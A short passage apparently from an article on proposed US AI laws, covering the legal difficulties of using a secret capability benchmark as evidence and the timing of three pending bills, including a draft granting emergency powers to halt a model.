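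The classified benchmark would also be hard to use as evidence in court. A company accused of endangering the public could fairly ask to see the tasks its model had solved, and the government would want to keep them secret. If the judge examined them in private, the company could not explain what was wrong with them. If the government left them out, it might lose the case without its best evidence. A regulator with power to withhold approval could use a secret test much more easily, so independent checks on the test matter more under a licensing law than under the present voluntary one.

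None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. The SAFE draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. About the same length of time separates Claude Opus 4, the subject of METR's first review at Anthropic, from Mythos 5.2.
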